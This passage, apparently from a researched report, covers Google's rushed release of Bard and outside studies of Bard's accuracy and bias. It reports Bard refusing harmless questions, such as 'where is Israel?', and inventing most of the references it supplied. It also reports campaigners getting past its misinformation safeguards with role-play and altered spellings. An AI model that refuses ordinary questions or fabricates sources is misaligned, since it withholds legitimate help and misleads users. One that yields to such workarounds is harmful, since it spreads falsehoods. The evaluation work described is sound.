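The press reports cannot settle this. The claim that Gennai removed the recommendation rests on two unnamed people, and nobody outside the newsrooms can tell whether Bloomberg and the Times spoke to the same people, so the reports may not be independent. The Times interviewed 15 current and former employees in all, but some of them worked at Microsoft. People unhappy with a decision also have more reason to call a reporter than people content with it. Gennai, for her part, was defending her own conduct.

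The evaluation before and after Gennai's changes, and a record of what senior leaders received, would resolve most of the dispute, but Google has not published them. The text and date of the rule that kept reviewers from ruling on experiments would also help. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. If so, Gennai may not have broken any rule, and the critics' real complaint is that Google had no binding rule for these reviews.

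### What the word "experiment" changed

Google used the word "experiment" to warn the public, but according to Gennai, the label also meant that a decision was no longer up to the reviewers. Employees told Bloomberg that the company's leaders thought the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if Google called it an experiment.

There is a reasonable case for holding a trial like Bard's to a lower standard. People who join a waiting list and read a warning know roughly what they are getting, and a company can withdraw a small trial quickly. In a June 2023 interview with Fortune (2023), Pichai distinguished Bard from Google's search engine. Parents ask the search engine how much Tylenol to give a three-year-old, he said, and "there's no room to get that wrong". Bard was on a separate website and still at a very early stage.

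But the same parent could ask Bard the same question. At the March meeting, one employee asked why Google wanted to use language models for search, when they produce human-sounding text but are bad at facts. Krawczyk said that Bard was not search, but conceded that "we can't stop users from trying to use it like search". A disclaimer may make a parent more careful, but a wrong dose is just as dangerous on a page marked "experiment". Google seems to have accepted this for at least one kind of harm, since Gennai's 100% threshold for child safety also applied to experiments.

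The defence also grew weaker as Bard spread. Bard began as a limited trial with a waiting list in two countries, but by May Google was offering it in 180 countries, and Google kept the label until February 2024. The company has continued to make the same argument without the label. In November 2025 Pichai said that people must learn what these tools are good at and "not blindly trust everything they say", according to Tubefilter (2025).

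Google could investigate whether the warning protected anyone. It should be able to tell from its records how often people used the "Google it" button to check an answer, and it could run a trial comparing users who saw the warning with users who did not. No such results are public.

### The standard before and after ChatGPT

Four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior Google researcher, told The Associated Press that the company would not yet let people produce text in bulk without controls. "I don't think it would be responsible", he said. Google released Bard less than five months later.

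Several pieces of evidence, including the "Green Lane" and Gennai's remark about fairness, suggest that Google lowered its standard in between. In a recording that the Times reviewed, Gennai described a meeting that Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, held after ChatGPT's release. Walker told the executives who review advanced technology that releasing AI was "the company priority" and asked them to fast-track projects, though some said they would maintain safety standards. Google told The Wall Street Journal that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products, and that there was so much excitement that it wanted to get Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect. The recording and Google's own statement are stronger evidence than the anonymous interviews.

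Microsoft was under the same pressure. One of its executives, Sam Schillace, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry now about things that could be fixed later.

Google's defenders can answer that the product had changed. The company said that LaMDA had become safer and more accurate over the years, and it released only a small version with added guardrails. They can also point to Pichai's comment to Hard Fork that the company had perhaps looked more at where these models go wrong, while ChatGPT's users saw their potential. A company that weighs benefits against harms can change its decision without changing its standard if it finds that the benefits are larger than it thought. This may explain part of the change, but it does not explain why an acceptable fairness score would fall from 99% to 80 or 85%.

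Google's readiness scores could settle whether Bard was released too early. If Bard scored clearly higher in March 2023 than the versions of LaMDA that executives had refused to release, it had improved enough to justify releasing it. If it scored about the same, Google had lowered its standard, which is more likely on the published evidence, at least for fairness.

### What Google's leaders said later

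Pichai has since defended the delay more than the release. At a conference in October 2025, he said that Google's chatbot had not reached a level where people "would have been okay with Google putting out that product", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. He was nevertheless excited when ChatGPT appeared, "because I knew the window had shifted". He came close to saying that a competitor's release changed what Google could release. In the same talk, he guessed that Google would otherwise have launched its chatbot a few months later. Taken literally, that means about March 2023 anyway, which is hard to reconcile with the emergency reassignment of staff in December 2022.

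Sergey Brin was harsher about the delay. In *Google Origins and AI Futures* (Brin, 2025), a talk at Stanford University, he said that Google "for sure messed up". He said it had invested too little after publishing the transformer, the 2017 design behind both ChatGPT and Bard, and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". But when a student asked about mistakes to avoid, he cited a premature release, saying he had tried to sell Google Glass, a pair of computerised spectacles, before it was good enough.

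In April 2026 Pichai said that the version of LaMDA he had seen inside Google was "a lot more toxic" and that the company had "a higher bar, maybe", PPC Land reported. He and Brin were explaining the same delay, which Pichai attributed to quality and Brin to fear. Neither was discussing whether Google should have held Bard back in March 2023. By November 2025 an analyst in Fortune (2025) was calling Google "a sleeping giant that is now fully awake", but its commercial recovery does not settle that question either, because investors can profit from a product that was not ready for its first users.

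Google still releases new kinds of product in stages. AI Mode, its conversational form of search, began in March 2025 as an experiment in Search Labs, where people can try unfinished tools. In Hard Fork's *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (2026), Pichai described Spark, an AI agent that can carry out tasks such as reorganising a calendar. He was already using it in his work account, and Google planned to release it to the public that summer. He compared the process to getting people to sit in the back of a self-driving car, which Google had done "in steps", and said he did not want to move too fast because attackers can hack such systems.

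When the interviewers asked about government checks before release, Pichai also spoke favourably of a planned US executive order on AI, though he had not yet seen the details. But Google still fixes some problems only after release. Its model Gemini 3.5 Flash had been out for a day when he gave the interview, and users were already complaining about its quality. Pichai said there could be some regressions and that Google would fix them quickly.

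## How accurate and how biased Bard's answers were

Google has not published the scores it used to judge whether Bard was ready, so the best evidence about the chatbot's reliability comes from outsiders, who began testing it within two weeks of its release on 21 March 2023. Bard ran on LaMDA until May, on PaLM 2 until December and then on Gemini Pro. By July, the head of Google's UK business, Debbie Weinstein, was saying that people could not trust Bard for accurate information (Prakash, 2023, *Google U.K. boss says you can’t trust its chatbot Bard*).

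### Puzzles with and without an answer online

*Chatbots put to the test in math and logic problems* (Plevris, Papazafeiropoulos and Jiménez Rios, 2023) compared Bard in May 2023 with ChatGPT running on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4. Each chatbot had three attempts at each of 30 questions and scored a point for every correct final answer. Fifteen were original questions that nobody could find online in the same wording. The other 15 came from websites that usually also gave the solution.

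| Chatbot | Original questions | Published questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 18 of 45 (40%) | 36 of 45 (80%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 24 of 45 (53%) | 19 of 45 (42%) | 43 of 90 (48%) |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 36 of 45 (80%) | 28 of 45 (62%) | 64 of 90 (71%) |

Bard did worse than both versions of ChatGPT on the original questions but better than both on the published ones. Plevris and colleagues think this is probably because Bard could search the internet and ChatGPT could not. In one published riddle, the solver has to work out which of three people always tells the truth, which always lies and which may do either. Bard solved it in all three attempts, while neither version of ChatGPT solved it once.

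Looking up answers can't be the whole explanation. Bard got full marks on an original question that closely resembled one of the published riddles, so it did not need to look up that answer. It also failed two times out of three on a simple published problem about how many marbles three children have. Still, the gap between 40% and 80% is large, so a test made of well-known questions would have overstated Bard's ability.

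The paper does not name the model Bard was using. It was probably PaLM 2, since the researchers consulted the puzzle websites on 11 and 12 May, just after Google switched Bard to it.

Bard also did significantly worse than ChatGPT in an experiment with 140 easy and medium programming problems, which Billah and Codabux (2024) cite in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Programming Platforms?*

### Invented references

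Bard did worst at finding research papers, a task that should have suited a chatbot with a search engine. In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) took 11 published reviews of research on shoulder injuries, which cited 109 papers in total. They gave each chatbot the reviewers' criteria and asked it to find suitable papers. They tested the versions available in July 2023, when Bard ran on PaLM 2, and counted a reference as invented if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong.

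Bard invented 95 (91%) of the 104 references it supplied, compared with 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. Bard found none of the 109 papers, while GPT-3.5 found 13 and GPT-4 found 15, so all three were of little use for the task. In one list, four of Bard's five titles began with the same nine words about preventing bleeding in arthroscopic surgery.

The study covers only one medical topic, and the researchers kept whichever of two prompts produced the longer list, which may have encouraged invention. Neither point explains why Bard did so much worse than ChatGPT on the same task. Bard had access to the web but evidently did not use it to check whether the papers existed. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found that every tool tested except one, a specialised medical service, still returned some invented references.

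### Falsehoods on request

Two organisations tested whether Bard would write misinformation when asked. These tests measured its safeguards, not how often it misled people who asked honest questions.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published *Misinformation on Bard, Google’s new AI chat* on 5 April 2023, when Bard still ran on LaMDA. Its researchers chose 100 false narratives and spent up to 15 minutes on each, trying different prompts. Bard produced false text on 96 of them, and on 78 it added nothing to correct the claim. It left the claim uncorrected for all ten narratives about climate change but for only five of the ten about vaccines.

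When the researchers asked simple questions, Bard usually refused or disagreed. They got around its safeguards by asking it to play a role, as Fortune (2023) reported, or by changing a spelling, for example to "C0V1D". The figure of 78 therefore measures what a determined person could get Bard to say in 15 minutes. The group did not test any other chatbot.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked Bard and two versions of ChatGPT for articles and posts promoting 100 known falsehoods, often in the voice of someone known for spreading them. Bard complied for 76, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 for 80 and ChatGPT with GPT-4 for all 100, according to The Star's *Google’s Bard writes convincingly about known conspiracy theories* (2023). For instance, Bard refuted the claim that bras cause breast cancer, while both versions of ChatGPT repeated it. GPT-4 was the best of the three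 at original maths problems but also the most likely to write propaganda, so a more capable chatbot doesn't necessarily have better safeguards.

Google replied that Bard was an "early experiment", that its rules prohibited using it to mislead people, and that user feedback was improving it. Max Kreminski, an AI researcher at Santa Clara University, doubted that anyone could fix the problem completely. He compared penalising every kind of falsehood to "an infinitely large game of whack-a-mole".

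### Questions about the war in Ukraine

A test from October 2023 comes closer to ordinary use, because the researchers asked direct questions without trying to trick the chatbots. For *Stochastic lies*, they asked Bard, Microsoft's Bing Chat and Perplexity, a search service built on a language model, 28 questions about common Russian disinformation. They asked each question four times and compared the replies with answers that three experts had agreed on.

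Bard fully matched the experts in 73% of its answers, compared with 64% for Perplexity and 56% for Bing Chat. All three consistently denied that Nazis ruled Ukraine and that Ukraine had staged the massacre at Bucha. Perplexity and Bing Chat also firmly rejected the false claim that Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas region, but Bard treated it as open to debate. Bard rarely cited its sources, while the other two usually did, so its answers were the hardest to check.

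### Did PaLM 2 and Gemini Pro improve the answers?

NewsGuard repeated its test in August 2023, after Bard's move to PaLM 2. Brewster and Sadeghi (2023), in *Red-Teaming Finds OpenAI’s ChatGPT and Google’s Bard Still Spread Misinformation*, reported that Bard repeated 80 of 100 falsehoods and GPT-4 repeated 98. They used a new set of falsehoods, and Bard's change from 76 to 80 is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign of improvement. NewsGuard was offering audits of this kind to AI companies, which gave it a commercial interest in the problem. It also counted an answer as misinformation even if the chatbot went on to debunk it. Brewster and Sadeghi noted that Bard did so more often than GPT-4, so the scores understate the difference between them.

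The evidence on Gemini Pro comes from after Bard was renamed Gemini. In *LLMs as information warriors?*, Makhortykh, Baghumyan and colleagues (2024) asked Bard 28 questions about Ukraine in October 2023 and asked Gemini the same questions in May 2024. They do not say which Gemini model they used, but Billah and Codabux, who tested the free chatbot that spring, identify theirs as Gemini 1.0 Pro.

In English, the share of accurate answers rose by 11 percentage points to 75%, or from 18 to 21 of the 28 questions, each asked once. This is weak evidence of progress, because *Stochastic lies* had found that the same chatbot could give very different answers to an identical question. Perplexity improved far more in English over the same months, from 61% to 96%. Google's chatbot got worse in languages with less training text than English.

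### Stereotyped treatment of groups

People used the word "bias" for two faults in Bard that can occur independently. One is stereotyping, in which a chatbot's answer about a person depends on a false belief about that person's race, sex or other group. The other is political slant, in which a chatbot favours one side of a political dispute.

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked four chatbots nine questions that invited discredited beliefs about race. They asked each question five times between May and August 2023, when Bard ran on PaLM 2. Two doctors judged every answer, and a third settled disagreements. Bard, Claude and two versions of ChatGPT all repeated such beliefs in some of their answers.

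All four chatbots falsely said that Black and white skin differ in thickness. They also based their answers on race when asked how to calculate lung capacity for a Black patient, but not when the question left race out. A doctor who expects lower lung capacity in Black patients may miss a disease.

GPT-4 correctly answered in all five attempts that Black and white patients have the same pain threshold. Bard did not claim a biological difference either, but it suggested without evidence that some Black patients might report less pain because they see it as a sign of weakness. All the chatbots correctly denied that white people have larger brains. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human feedback during training may have corrected well-known myths like this one but missed the more technical ones.

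With 45 answers from each chatbot, the study is large enough to show that the fault existed but too small to rank the chatbots precisely. A similar fault appeared after Bard was renamed Gemini. *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* had chatbots write fictional cancer cases and found that both ChatGPT and Gemini linked Black and Hispanic patients with substance abuse more often than white or Asian patients.

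The Tom's Hardware article *Google's AI Bots Tout 'Benefits' of Genocide, Slavery, Fascism, Other Evils* reported that Bard, when asked whether slavery was beneficial, said there was "no easy answer" and listed pros and cons. Bing Chat answered that slavery had benefited only the slave owners. A single exchange like this shows that Bard could give such an answer, but not how often it did.

### Political slant

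*ChatGPT and Bard Responses to Polarizing Questions* (2023) compared how the two chatbots handled subjects such as abortion, a universal basic income and police brutality. ChatGPT usually began by saying that it had no personal opinions and then summarised opposing views. Bard answered conversationally and generally did not mention that it was a language model. A reader could therefore more easily mistake Bard's answer for a considered judgement, although this difference in style is not itself a slant.

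The evidence of slant is stronger on Russian politics. In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) asked Bard, ChatGPT and Bing Chat about Russian, Ukrainian and American politicians in English, Russian and Ukrainian. Bard consistently refused to answer questions in Russian about Vladimir Putin, even when Google Search had the information. It was also more likely than the other two chatbots to make false claims about opponents of the Russian government, such as Alexei Navalny and Volodymyr Zelenskyy.

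Bard's refusals generally matched the censorship rules that the Russian authorities had reportedly given to the search company Yandex. Google may not have been following those rules, since a cautious company might block questions about a controversial leader for its own reasons, but the effect on a Russian speaker would be the same. According to Urman and Makhortykh, Bard both protected Putin from scrutiny and spread falsehoods about his opponents, and that combination is a slant whatever Google intended.

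### What a refusal does to the score

Refusing to answer some questions can make a chatbot look more accurate. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 70 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and Google then adds a filter that blocks 20 questions from each group. The error rate falls from 30% to about 17% of the questions it answers, because only 10 of the remaining 60 answers are wrong. But the chatbot also gives 50 correct answers instead of 70.

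Bard refused questions about Putin, and it handled Israel and Palestine similarly. In October 2023, after the Hamas attacks on Israel, it refused every question about either, including "where is Israel?", VentureBeat reported. Peli Greitzer, the researcher who noticed this, thought it "probably better than the alternative". That is reasonable for questions about an attack still in the news, because early reports are often wrong, but refusing is hard to defend when the answer is in any atlas.

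In the medical study, Bard explained how to "estimate" a patient's kidney function but would not respond when the doctors wrote "calculate" instead. In the study of references, it returned no papers for one of the 11 reviews, so that review added nothing to its count of made-up references.

The misinformation tests rightly counted a refusal to write Holocaust denial as a success, but a fair test of factual questions has to report correct answers, false answers and refusals separately. Google's chatbot has remained cautious about politics. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that the Gemini app refused most often when asked about political figures from the United States and other developed countries.

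### The people and the button that checked Bard's answers

Google used contract workers from companies such as Appen and Accenture to rate Bard's answers. Bloomberg reported in July 2023 that some had as little as three minutes to check an answer and earned as little as $14 an hour. One had warned the US Congress that the pace could make Bard dangerous. Google replied that it did not employ the workers and that its suppliers set their pay and working conditions.

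The reply addresses the complaint about pay better than the one about time. Three minutes is not long enough to check a page of medical claims, and an invented reference looks real until someone searches for it. Writing about chatbots in general, Chelli and colleagues said that the people who rate answers during training do not verify them in specialised fields such as medicine.

The fact-check button that Google added in September 2023 marked a sentence green if a search found similar content, and orange if it found something different or nothing relevant. Most of the tests described here predate the button, and Google did not publish how often the marks were right. The button would probably have helped with invented references, because a search for a paper that does not exist should find nothing.

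The button was less useful for checking popular falsehoods, since a similar statement on the web may be just as false. NewsGuard had found this weakness in Bard's own citations that August. Bard supported a conspiracy theory about the 2020 US election by citing a message board for believers in QAnon, a far-right conspiracy movement. It also cited Wikipedia pages when it falsely claimed that a drug company owned the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

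### The images of February 2024

About two weeks after Google renamed Bard, users found that Gemini's image generator drew people of colour when they asked for pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War. Google stopped the generator from making images of people on 22 February 2024. Google explained that it had tuned the generator to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The generator had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

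Bard's medical answers repeated old prejudices that were probably in its training text. The problem with the images had nearly the opposite cause, because Google had tried to correct for that kind of prejudice and did so where it made no sense. The two faults need different remedies, and the image controversy is not evidence about the accuracy of Bard's written answers in 2023.

### Gemini's accuracy in 2025 and 2026

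Bard's scores are now only of historical interest, because Google has replaced every model that produced them. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) tested whether Russian outlets had taught Gemini 2.5 Flash and three other chatbots disinformation by publishing large amounts of it online, and found little evidence that they had.

Euronews (2026) reported in February on a study by the organisation Policy Genome, which asked chatbots seven questions about the war in Ukraine, each in three languages. According to the Kyiv Independent, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok were between 86% and 95% accurate and endorsed no propaganda. If each answer counted equally, they got 18 to 20 of 21 answers right, so the test is too small to separate the four. Bard was asked different questions in 2023, so these scores cannot be compared directly with its 73%. The chatbots' errors were milder than Bard's but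 similar in kind. When asked who had provoked the conflict, they often presented both sides as if the answer were in doubt.
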